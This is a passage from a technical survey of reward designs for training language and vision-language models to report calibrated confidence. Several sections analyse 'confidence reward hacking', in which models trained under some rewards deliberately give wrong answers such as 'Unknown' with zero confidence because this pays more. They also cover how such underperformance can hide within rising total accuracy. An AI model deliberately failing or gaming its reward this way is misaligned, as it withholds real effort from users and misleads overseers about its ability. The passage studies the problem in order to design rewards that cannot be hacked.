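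This mathematics model wrote mostly generic analyses. Damani and colleagues therefore trained another version that first learned from 500 analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its ECE on mathematics fell to 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. This version often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

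### When a deliberate wrong answer pays more

RLCR gives the correctness reward and the Brier penalty equal weight, and this balance matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest model's expected reward is

$$p - 2p(1-p) = 2p^2 - p$$

This expected reward is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.12 if it gives its best answer and an honest confidence of 0.3, but it gets 0 if it writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues use the term "confidence reward hacking" for answering wrongly on purpose, with low confidence, because the reward is higher.

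Adding a log penalty to the correctness reward creates the same problem. The honest expected reward is then

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative for every $p$ between 0 and about 0.648.

| Chance of being right | Correctness-only | RLCR | Brier term doubled | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
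| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | +0.28 | +0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | +0.72 | +0.57 |

Where a column contains a negative number, the model would earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Both rewards are still strictly proper, so whatever answer the model gives, it does best to report its confidence honestly. A model that hacks the reward this way is perfectly calibrated, because it reports zero confidence in answers that are always wrong.

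As Tan and colleagues point out, a model can deliberately lower its chance of being right, $p$, to any level. If its best effort has a 0.6 chance of being right, it could answer properly half the time, write gibberish the other half, and honestly report a confidence of 0.3. A safe reward must therefore rise with $p$ over the whole range. Doubling the Brier term makes the expected reward for honest confidence fall until $p$ reaches 0.25 and rise afterwards. Between 0.25 and 0.5, a small improvement in accuracy raises the reward, but failing on purpose every time raises it more.

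### A test for safe rewards

Tan and colleagues give general conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked in this way. As before, let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honest reporting requires a function $h$, never positive, with $f' = (c-1)h$ and $g' = c\,h$. These conditions make $f$ rise with confidence and $g$ fall. An honest model then earns $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, and the slope of this is

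$$f(p) - g(p) + \big[\,p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p)\,\big] = f(p) - g(p)$$

The bracket vanishes because of the honesty condition. More accuracy therefore earns more wherever a right answer pays more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, the gap between them is smallest at the lowest confidence, and one comparison is enough:

$$f(0) \ge g(0)$$

At zero confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. If the reward is undefined at 0, this condition applies to the limit as confidence approaches 0. If $h$ is also strictly negative, honesty with full effort is the only best policy.

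RLCR just passes, since both values are 0. Any larger weight on the Brier term fails. Doubling it, for example, gives −1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The correctness-only reward passes, with 1 and 0, but its $h$ is zero, so it provides no incentive for honesty. Log loss fails at any weight, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero.

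Clipping limits that penalty. If the reward treats every confidence below $\epsilon$ as $\epsilon$, and every confidence above $1-\epsilon$ as $1-\epsilon$, the log penalty can't exceed $-\ln\epsilon$. With a weight $k$ on the log score, the test becomes

$$k\,\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} \le 1$$

Clipping is therefore enough only if the weight is also small. At full weight, $\epsilon$ would have to be at least 0.27, and the model could only report confidence between 0.27 and 0.73. Tan and colleagues suggest clipping at 1/203 with a weight of $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, which meets the condition exactly.

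### Does hacking happen in training?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each of these rewards, without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy depended heavily on the dataset. In their modified HotpotQA, the hard questions are the ones missing both relevant passages.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
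|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 | 0.531 | 0.323 |
| RLCR | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 | 0.511 | 0.312 |
| Brier term doubled | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.319 |
| Log score, weight 1 | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.275 |
| Log score, weight 0.19 | 0.627 | 0.420 | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.314 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, doubling the Brier term cut accuracy by 54% on hard questions, from 0.210 to 0.096, but by 16% on easy ones. The theory predicts this pattern, because hard questions more often fall below the 50% threshold. The log score at full weight has a higher threshold and reduced accuracy more. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to almost zero at every difficulty level under both rewards. By the end of training, a model hacking the reward might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

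If the relevant passages are missing, a user may find "Unknown" more useful than a guess that is right a fifth of the time. But the model also answered "Unknown" to many questions it could have answered, including easy ones. Selective hacking is hard to notice because total accuracy can keep rising during training while the model stops trying to answer the hardest questions.

BigMath fits the theory less well. Its hard questions had an average accuracy of 0.323 under the correctness-only reward, well below the 50% threshold, yet doubling the Brier term lowered this only to 0.319. The average may combine questions the model nearly always gets right with questions it nearly always gets wrong. Giving up on the second kind would hardly affect accuracy. The model may also never have discovered the hack, since a reward can favour a policy that training doesn't find.

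Damani and colleagues' results also suggest that hacking is not inevitable. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with a reward of correctness plus the full log score and saw no sign of hacking, even though the starting model's accuracy of 39.7% was far below the 64.8% threshold. Accuracy after training was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

Damani and colleagues did produce a complete collapse in a small artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. With the log score, it learned to give the invalid answer −1 with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0. With RLCR, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02. The prompt stated that the model could answer −1 with zero confidence, so the model did not have to discover the hack. They think that hacking depends on the data and the size of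 the model.

### Training the confidence but not the answer

A model cannot hack the reward by changing its answer if training does not update the answer tokens. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using a clipped log score and no correctness reward. The model first generates an answer, which then becomes part of the prompt. In a separate step it writes a confidence from 0 to 10, and training updates only these confidence tokens. Since $p$ is fixed, the log score only favours the honest number. Clipping mainly avoids the logarithm of zero, and it affects the best report only very near 0 and 1.

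After PPO training on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The model had nearly always stated a confidence of 8 or more before training, but used a much wider range afterwards.

The improvement carried over only partly to other questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, ECE stayed about the same (0.282 to 0.293), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Results also differed between models. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B still had an ECE of 0.148 on TriviaQA after training on it, despite an AUROC of 0.907.

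Damani and colleagues tried a similar restriction on their correctness-only model. Training it with the Brier score alone had destroyed its accuracy, but accuracy stayed at 62.0% when they applied the same reward only to the written analysis and the confidence. The resulting ECE of 0.08 and AUROC of only 0.53 show that the model had learned a suitable overall level of confidence but little about which answers were likely to be wrong. They suggest that correctness-only training may have left the model with too little entropy to be a good starting point. This fits the problem with RLCR groups in which every confidence is the same.

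*Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the same group in Munich, uses the clipped log score again in a system that diagnoses patients with abdominal disease from written records. The model names the most likely diagnosis and its confidence, then decides whether to order another test. Training alternates between supervised learning on the correct diagnosis, reinforcement learning on the confidence and reinforcement learning on the choice of tests. The supervised rounds train the model to name the correct diagnosis, which the log score alone would not do.

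### From penalties for wrong answers to RLCR

Another way to discourage confident errors is to penalise wrong answers and let the model abstain. The scheme described earlier, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. Another version gives 1 for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ turns this version into the first, so the best policy is the same.

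Kalai and colleagues propose this mainly for tests, not training, and want each question to include the scoring rule. They tried it on 4,326 short factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating the rule helped. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0.75 and 0.90, all four models scored below zero even with the rule in the prompt, so each would have done better by abstaining every time.

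A reward with a single threshold trains a model to decide whether to answer, but not to state how confident it is. Damani and colleagues trained a model with half a point for abstaining, which sets the threshold at 0.5. When they later asked the model for its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of a model trained only on correctness.

Averaging over many thresholds solves this. Suppose the model states a confidence $c$, and the scorer then picks a threshold $t$ at random. If $t$ is below $c$, the answer counts and the usual penalty applies. Otherwise the response counts as an abstention. With $w(t)$ as the weight on each threshold, the average rewards for right and wrong answers are

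$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Tan and colleagues, building on earlier work by Wu and colleagues, prove that every reward of this form passes their test. They also prove the converse: apart from constants added to $f$ and $g$, every safe reward has this form. For RLCR the weight is $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, which gives

$$f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

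The RLCR reward is therefore an average of penalty schemes that gives low thresholds more weight than high ones. Weighting all thresholds equally gives $f(c) = c$ and $g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$. This reward is called the Brier-log hybrid because it behaves like half the RLCR reward at low confidence and like log loss at high confidence.

### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

All these safe rewards have their optimum at honest confidence, but they penalise departures from it differently. A model that states $c$ when its true chance is $p$ loses

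$$\int_p^c (x-p)\,\lvert h(x)\rvert\,dx$$

For RLCR, $\lvert h\rvert$ is 2 everywhere, so the loss is $(c-p)^2$ whether the model claims too much or too little. For the Brier-log hybrid, $\lvert h\rvert$ is $1/(1-c)$, which grows with confidence, so claiming too much loses more reward than claiming too little. Tan and colleagues also construct two adjustable families, Overconfidence-$k$ and Underconfidence-$k$, in which a larger $k$ makes the asymmetry stronger. They order all these rewards from overconfident to underconfident. The losses below are for a true chance of 0.6.

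| Reward, in order | Loss for stating 0.8 | Loss for stating 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 |

This kind of asymmetry in the reward would not affect a model that could calculate its exact chance of being right. Real models have to estimate that chance, so the reward favors errors in the direction it penalizes less.

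Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B with these rewards, and overconfidence generally decreased from the first reward in the list to the last. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. The correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident models, even though it does not depend on confidence, as the zeros in the table show. Tan and colleagues put it first because the Overconfidence-$k$ rewards approach it as $k$ grows. On BigMath, both RLCR and the hybrid left Qwen2.5-3B well calibrated.

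Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to that under correctness-only training, but the hybrid reward was much less accurate on DeepMath. Its accuracy was 0.331 on easy questions, 0.226 on medium ones and 0.292 on hard ones, compared with 0.531, 0.394 and 0.419 for the correctness-only reward.

Deliberate wrong answers cannot explain this, because the hybrid gives the model no advantage for them. A weak incentive to improve accuracy on hard questions might explain it. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B got 16% of the DeepMath questions right. At that level, a small gain in accuracy raises the expected reward for honest confidence only 0.18 times as much under the hybrid as under the correctness-only reward, and 0.33 times as much under RLCR. Large penalties early in training are another possible cause. The model began with a mean confidence of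 0.93, and a wrong answer at the highest confidence it could state carries a penalty of 4.3 under the hybrid, compared with about 1 under RLCR.

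## How can confidence be tied to what the image shows?

A model can be well calibrated on average without using the image if it always states its overall accuracy as its confidence, whether a diagram is sharp or smudged. Vision-language models are prone to this because they have learned from text which answers usually go with which questions, so they can answer fluently and confidently while relying little on the image.

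A single confidence score also doesn't show whether an error is more likely to come from reading the image or from reasoning about it. If a model reads a diagram correctly 60% of the time and then reasons correctly 90% of the time, it gets both steps right in 54% of cases. A second model with the two percentages swapped also gets 54%. A sharper image would help the first model, while the second needs better reasoning.

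### What RLCR achieves on images

RLCR's reward depends on the answer and the stated confidence but not directly on the image. RLCR was still the strongest existing method in the tests by Xiao and colleagues, cutting Qwen3-VL-4B's average ECE from 0.421 to 0.167.

Most of that improvement came from higher accuracy, since the upper limit on mean confidence fell only from 0.937 to 0.871. But the model's confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones better after training, with an AUROC of 0.694.

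### Two confidences instead of one

Xiao and colleagues' own method, VL-Calibration, splits the response into a description of the image and a chain of reasoning. The model gives each part its own confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, which is then divided by 10. With $v$ as the visual confidence and $r$ as the reasoning confidence, the confidence in the answer is their harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2vr}{v+r}$$

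The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. With a visual confidence of 0.2 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9, it is 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. A model that can barely read the image therefore can't make up for it with confident reasoning.

The chance that both steps are right is the product $vr$, where $v$ is the chance of a correct reading and $r$ is the chance of correct reasoning from it. For two confidences of 0.8, this product is 0.64, but the harmonic mean $\Phi$ is 0.8. Training compares $\Phi$ with the outcome, so the model has to shift one or both confidences to make $\Phi$ accurate, and they stop being literal probabilities for each step.

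In training runs that compared ways of combining the two numbers, the harmonic mean gave the lowest ECE, at 0.098. The geometric mean gave 0.107, the minimum 0.121 and the ordinary average 0.145. Xiao and colleagues do not report a run that multiplied the two numbers.

Their formula places the visual confidence directly after the description, but their prompt has the model give both numbers at the end, after the answer. By then the model's reasoning is already in the context and can influence the visual confidence.

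### A visual score without labels

A program can check the final answer, but the training data has no labels for whether the model read the image correctly. Xiao and colleagues estimate this from the model's own probabilities.

They first mask a random 80% of the image's patches and run the model again over the description it has already written. At each token, they measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original image and with the masked one. A large average divergence, $D$, means that the description depended on the image. They also calculate the average entropy, $H$, of the predictions with the original image. A low value means that the model was certain of its words. Apart from a small constant that avoids the logarithm of zero, the visual certainty score is

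$$S = \log D - \log H$$

The last step converts the score into a target between 0 and 1. Xiao and colleagues subtract the batch mean, divide by the batch's standard deviation and apply the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For example, a description with $D = 0.6$ and $H = 0.3$ has a score of 0.69, and one with $D = 0.1$ and $H = 0.4$ has a score of −1.39. If the batch's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the targets are 0.67 and 0.20.

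The extra pass over the description adds about 12 seconds to a 100-second training step for the 4B model. Using Gemini 3 Pro to judge every description instead would cost $0.03 per description, or $43,200 for the whole training run.

### The reward and the token weights

With $y$ as the outcome and $\tilde S$ as the visual target, the reward is

$$R = y - 2(\Phi - y)^2 - 0.4(v - \tilde S)^2$$

Suppose the model states a visual confidence of 0.6 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9, which makes $\Phi$ 0.72. If the visual target is 0.67, a right answer gets a reward of 0.84 and a wrong one gets −1.04. The visual term contributes only −0.002 in both cases because the stated visual confidence is close to the target.

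The visual term does not directly reward accurate perception, because a visual confidence of 0.2 with a target of 0.2 receives the same reward as a confidence of 0.8 with a target of 0.8.

VL-Calibration also changes how strongly training penalises individual tokens. If a response has a negative advantage, each token in its description gets the advantage multiplied by

$$1 + 0.1\,(1 - 2\tilde S_t)$$

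where $\tilde S_t$ is the token's own visual score, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within the response. An advantage of −1.29 becomes −1.42 for the least certain tokens and −1.16 for the most certain. The idea is to discourage guesses about the image without discouraging valid observations in a response that went wrong for another reason.

### Results after training

VL-Calibration did better than RLCR on average in all three models that Xiao and colleagues trained with both.

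| Model | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | RLCR | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RLCR | 0.731 | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VL-Calibration | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.071 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | RLCR | 0.656 | 0.649 | 0.209 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | VL-Calibration | 0.689 | 0.701 | 0.103 |

Higher accuracy alone does not explain VL-Calibration's improvement in calibration over RLCR. On Qwen3-VL-4B, its ECE was 0.069 lower than RLCR's and its accuracy 0.023 higher, so the upper limit on mean confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was 0.046 lower. Qwen3-VL-30B reached an ECE of 0.082 with VL-Calibration, but was compared only with an untrained baseline.

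VL-Calibration's average gains were not uniform across benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, whose designers removed questions that models could answer from text alone, the 4B model's ECE was 0.335 with VL-Calibration and 0.340 with RLCR. The method did much better on the part of MathVerse that also requires the image, with an ECE of 0.056 compared with 0.171. On MathVista, another mathematics benchmark, the 4B model was less accurate with VL-Calibration (0.730) than with the best earlier method (0.772). The paper nevertheless describes VL-Calibration as better on all metrics.

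The number of benchmarks also varies within the paper, from thirteen in the main table to twelve in the caption for the InternVL and 30B results and eight in the appendix. One of the thirteen is a subset of another, so some MathVerse questions count twice in the average.

### Which parts of the method matter?

Xiao and colleagues added the components to RLCR one at a time, using Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
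|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 0.688 | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from masking only | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Both, plus token reweighting | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Splitting the confidence barely improves calibration by itself, because a reward that depends only on the combined number does not train the visual confidence to reflect the image. Most of the improvement in ECE appears once the visual confidence has its own target.

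The entropy-only target has a slightly lower ECE than the combined one, although the text calls the combination best. The combination does have higher accuracy and AUROC. It also made training more stable, since entropy collapsed with the entropy-only target and grew out of control with the masking-only one. (The same table gives the untrained model an AUROC of 0.763, which is probably a copying error. The main table gives 0.524.)

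Token reweighting appears to lower ECE from 0.121 to 0.098, a large drop for a change of at most 10% in the weight of some tokens. Xiao and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.005 for ECE, but they measured it by running the finished model five times, so it doesn't include variation between training runs. In Fan and colleagues' text-only experiments, ECE after training with a Brier penalty varied by 0.012 between runs in mathematics, so part of the gain from reweighting could be chance.

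How the image is damaged matters more than Xiao and colleagues suggest when they call the method robust to this choice. Masking 20% of the image instead of 80% gave worse results than using entropy alone, and its ECE of 0.188 and accuracy of 0.650 were both worse than RLCR's. Masking the whole image gave an ECE of 0.142 and an accuracy of 0.691. Blur and noise worked nearly as well as 80% masking, with ECEs of 0.105 and 0.110.

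### What happens when the image is missing?

The most direct way to test whether confidence depends on the image is to remove the image. Xiao and colleagues did this with questions from DynaMath, keeping only the text.

| Model | Mean confidence with image | Mean confidence without image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 0.926 | 0.698 | 0.228 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 | 0.405 |
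| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 | 0.616 |

RLCR made the model's confidence depend more on the image, even though the RLCR reward has no visual term. The Brier penalty in that reward encourages the model to use any cue that helps predict its errors, and some of those cues are evidently visual. But when the model was asked about images it had not received, its stated confidence still averaged above 50%.

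VL-Calibration reduced this much further. The result is more impressive because the model never responded to a missing or masked image during training. Training used the masked copy only to score a description the model had written from the original image.

A missing image is easy to recognise, so a model could pass this test by learning to state low confidence whenever there is no picture, without becoming more sensitive to blur or small details. Xiao and colleagues also don't report the models' accuracy without the image, which calibrated confidence should match.

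The baseline mean confidence of 0.937 for RLCR on DynaMath in the table above is also doubtful. The main table gives RLCR an accuracy of 0.718 and an ECE of 0.165, so its mean confidence should be at most their sum, 0.883. The two tables may be based on different responses. The VL-Calibration figures are consistent, since accuracy plus ECE equals the reported mean confidence of 0.834.

### Does the visual target measure correct perception?

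The visual target is relative to the other scores in the batch. Standardising within the batch sets the average score to zero, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5. If training made the model twice as good at reading every image, the targets would still centre near 0.5, and a score two standard deviations above the mean would give a target of only 0.88.

This conflicts with calibration for a model that usually sees well. A visual confidence of 0.5 limits the harmonic mean to 0.67, even with a reasoning confidence of 1. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, and the visual target is a typical 0.5. Under the published weights and the scale of 0 to 10, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a visual confidence of 0.7 and a reasoning confidence of 1. These combine to 0.82, which understates its 90% chance of being right.

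The calibration term seems to outweigh this effect. On A-OKVQA, a set of everyday questions about photographs, the 4B model had an accuracy of 0.875 and an ECE of 0.017. Its mean combined confidence must therefore have been at least 0.858, and its average visual confidence at least 0.75. The model had learned to exceed the typical target when its answers were usually right. The target probably helps the model learn which descriptions deserve more confidence than others, rather than the right overall level of confidence.

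A more basic problem is that the score measures how much a prediction depends on the image and how certain it is, but not whether it is correct. A model that misreads a 3 as an 8 can score highly if its prediction has low entropy and changes when the digit is masked. Token reweighting would then reduce the penalty for the misread digit.

Xiao and colleagues checked the score against Gemini 3 Pro's judgements of 1,500 image descriptions. The score separated correct descriptions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, which was better than the alternatives they tried but far from perfect. They also labelled 1,000 responses by hand. Before training, mean visual confidence was 0.91 when the model had read the image correctly and 0.74 when it had not. After training, these averages fell to 0.79 and 0.36.

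Models still misread some images with confidence. Xiao and colleagues examined wrong answers with high combined confidence and found that the most common cause was misread or invented visual details. In these cases, visual confidence averaged 0.72, compared with 0.58 for reasoning confidence.

*SAVOR* (2026) applies a similar idea to smaller parts of the response. It combines a Brier penalty on the answer's confidence with a penalty for high confidence in individual phrases that the image doesn't support. This could locate a misreading more precisely, but it too depends on how accurately the training system identifies which phrases are supported.

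### Why did the model not learn to answer wrongly?

VL-Calibration gives the Brier penalty a weight of 2, and at that weight a deliberately wrong answer can get a higher reward than an honest attempt. The visual term doesn't prevent this. A model could describe the image properly, match the visual target, give a wrong answer and state a reasoning confidence of 0. The harmonic mean and the reward would then both be 0, whereas the average reward for an honest attempt is negative when its chance of success is below 50%.

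Yet accuracy rose, even on benchmarks where the model is usually wrong. On MathVision, a set of competition problems, the 4B model's accuracy was 0.483 with VL-Calibration and 0.440 with the best earlier method. On MMMU-Pro, the figures were 0.458 and 0.436. If the model had often failed on purpose, these scores would have been lower.

The confidence values that the model tries during training may explain part of this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of reinforcement learning learns only from values the model actually samples. At a fixed combined confidence $\Phi$, a right answer earns

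$$[1 - 2(1-\Phi)^2] - [-2\Phi^2] = 4\Phi - 1$$

more than a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, the difference is 2.6 in favour of the right answer. A wrong answer earns more only when confidence is below 0.25, which an overconfident model rarely states. Early in training, then, the doubled penalty strongly favours accuracy.

High starting confidence can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues' text-only model was also highly confident before training on DeepMath, and its accuracy still collapsed under the doubled penalty. That model initially got only 16% of the DeepMath questions right. Before its own training, Qwen3-VL-4B got 62% right on held-out questions from the collection that supplied VL-Calibration's training data, so the hack would have increased the reward on fewer questions. The penalty for drifting from the reference model also discourages nonsense answers.

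None of these explanations has been tested directly. Accuracy might have risen further without the doubled penalty, but Xiao and colleagues don't report results with a calibration weight of 1. The model may also have given up on a few very hard questions, which the averages might not show.

### Comparing clean and noisy images

Another approach is to reward the model for being less certain when the image is worse. Cui and colleagues measure certainty by the confidence the model states, while Du and colleagues, in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, use token probabilities. Du and colleagues add noise to the regions of each training image that matter most to the question, then sample responses to both the original and the noisy image.

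Their measure of certainty is the average negative log-probability of the $k$ likeliest tokens at each position. Higher values mean more certainty, although the text states the opposite. With $k = 2$, for example, two equally likely tokens give 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. If $C$ is the certainty with the clean image, $C'$ the certainty with the noisy one and $C_{\text{norm}}$ a normalised version of $C$, the confidence reward is

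$$\alpha \tanh\big(\beta(C - C')\big) + (2y-1)\,C_{\text{norm}}$$

The first term rewards a drop in certainty when the image is noisy. The second adds the normalised certainty for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. If $p$ is the chance of being right, the second term's expected value is $(2p-1)C_{\text{norm}}$, which is highest at full certainty whenever $p$ is above one half. A reward based on the plain distance between confidence and outcome has the same flaw.

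The first term has a subtler problem. Du and colleagues update the model only on responses to the clean image, and those responses can't affect $C'$. Within a group, a response therefore earns more from this term only if its $C$ is higher, so the direct effect is to make the model more certain about clean images rather than less certain about noisy ones.

The results fit this analysis. On Math-Vision, noise lowered certainty by 0.32 in the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 1.39 after training. These are differences from the clean image, so they don't show whether certainty fell on noisy images or rose on clean ones. On clean images, ECE fell only from 64.6 to 62.2 points, while accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 23.0% to 26.4%. The sum of ECE and accuracy rose slightly, from 87.5 to 88.6, so the higher accuracy could account for the whole improvement in ECE. AUROC did improve, from 54.8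 to 59.4.

Most of Du and colleagues' accuracy gains come from a procedure used at test time. The model answers each question several times and weights the answers by certainty, while a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, criticises them and votes. This raised accuracy on Math-Vision to 38.0% without the new training and 42.4% with it. On a smaller version of the benchmark, accuracy was 43.8% when Gemini criticised and voted but 32.6% when the answering model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did this itself, so Gemini accounted for much of the gain.

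### Rewards that use confidence to improve accuracy

Some methods reward changes in the model's confidence without trying to calibrate it. *VES-RFT*, by Hou, Li and colleagues, aims to stop models from describing objects that aren't in the picture. It rewards the model according to how much lower the entropy of its decision is with the image than without it. A second reward is based on checking the objects against the image's annotations.

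Suppose a model is asked whether a photograph contains a dog. Without the image, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 0.69. With the image, the probability rises to 0.95 and the entropy falls to 0.20, a reduction of 0.49. The reduction would be the same if there were no dog, so the method needs the second reward. Rewarding this reduction could also make the model too certain when the photograph is too blurred to show whether there is a dog.

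For yes-or-no questions, the entropy gap is the same for every rollout in a group because it depends only on the question and the image. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the gap can affect the update only if its effect on the final reward depends on the sampled answer. For captions, the gap varies with the text the model writes.

The *Supplementary Materials for "VES-RFT"* (2026) report that VES-RFT raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present, from 82.0% to 87.0%. On blurred or partly hidden images, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 75.8%. Accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower on these images both with and without VES-RFT, so the method improved accuracy overall without making the model much more robust to poor images. Neither the abstract nor the supplement reports calibration.

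*PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) rewards each reasoning step that makes the known right answer more probable. If a step raises that answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain in log-probability is $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Unlike a correctness-only reward, this can identify useful steps in a response that ends in a wrong answer.

PDCR scales the gains from reading the image and the gains from reasoning about it separately, because they differ in size. To tell the two kinds of step apart, it compares each step's probability given the real image with its probability given a blank white one, and labels the step visual if the difference is large. These labels matched existing ones for 76.2% of steps.

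Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 52.9% accuracy over seven benchmarks with PDCR, 52.2% when all steps shared one scale, and 51.5% with ordinary GRPO. Sorting the steps at random gave 52.3%, so the visual sorting itself added about 0.6 points.

PDCR could also affect calibration. Without discounting, the gains from all the steps add up to the final log-probability of the right answer minus its starting value. That final log-probability is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. But PDCR rescales the gains within each group, and Bereket and Leskovec's results show that rescaling can undo the benefit of a proper score. Yoon and colleagues' main results cover only accuracy.

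### Does longer reasoning weaken the link to the image?

Even if a model reads the image correctly at first, it may rely on the image less as it reasons. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by interrupting three vision-language reasoning models at various points and making them answer immediately. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. It ended more than two points below its peak on MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail.

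Tian and colleagues then used GPT-5 to classify the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1. Misreading the image accounted for 55.2% of errors and faulty logic for 33.1%. The model could have avoided many of the misreadings by stopping earlier. Tian and colleagues put this share at 32.35%, apparently of the misreadings, but they write in their introduction that most of the misreadings were recoverable. The two statements are consistent if 32.35% is a share of all errors, since that would be about 59% of the misreadings.

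This measure overstates the harm from long reasoning, as Tian and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling it loose. An error counts as recoverable if the model gives the right answer at any earlier point, so a model that changes its guess several times will sometimes be right by chance.

In one study, the model's attention to the image fell to almost nothing as its response grew longer. This doesn't prove that the model forgot the image, since it may already have copied the relevant details into its text. Showing the image again at intervals during the reasoning raised accuracy by about 1.5 points, which is better evidence of forgetting.

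Tian and colleagues' training method, VAPO, inserts true and false statements about the image at 20 points in the reasoning and rewards the model for judging them correctly. The model earns this reward only if its final answer is correct, so it can't gain by writing a very short response that ignores the question. The 7B model averaged 51.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for Vision-R1, and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 59.9%.

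These experiments measured accuracy and attention, not confidence. But if a model does rely less on the image late in its response, the end of the response is a poor place to have it rate how well it saw the image. VL-Calibration's prompt has the model state its visual confidence there. Having the model state it directly after the description, as in the method's formula, might tie the number more closely to the image.

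## Can confidence be trained by comparing answers?

RLCR and VL-Calibration both compare each stated confidence with a target number. Ranking-Aware Calibration (RAC), a method for vision-language models by Cui and colleagues, instead compares two confidences and rewards the model when the better-supported answer has the higher one. It compares confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question, and in answers to clean and damaged copies of the same image.

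### The two losses

The ranking loss covers every pair of a right answer $i$ and a wrong answer $j$ in the same group of rollouts:

$$\ell^{\text{rank}}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ 0.05 - (c_i - c_j)\big)$$

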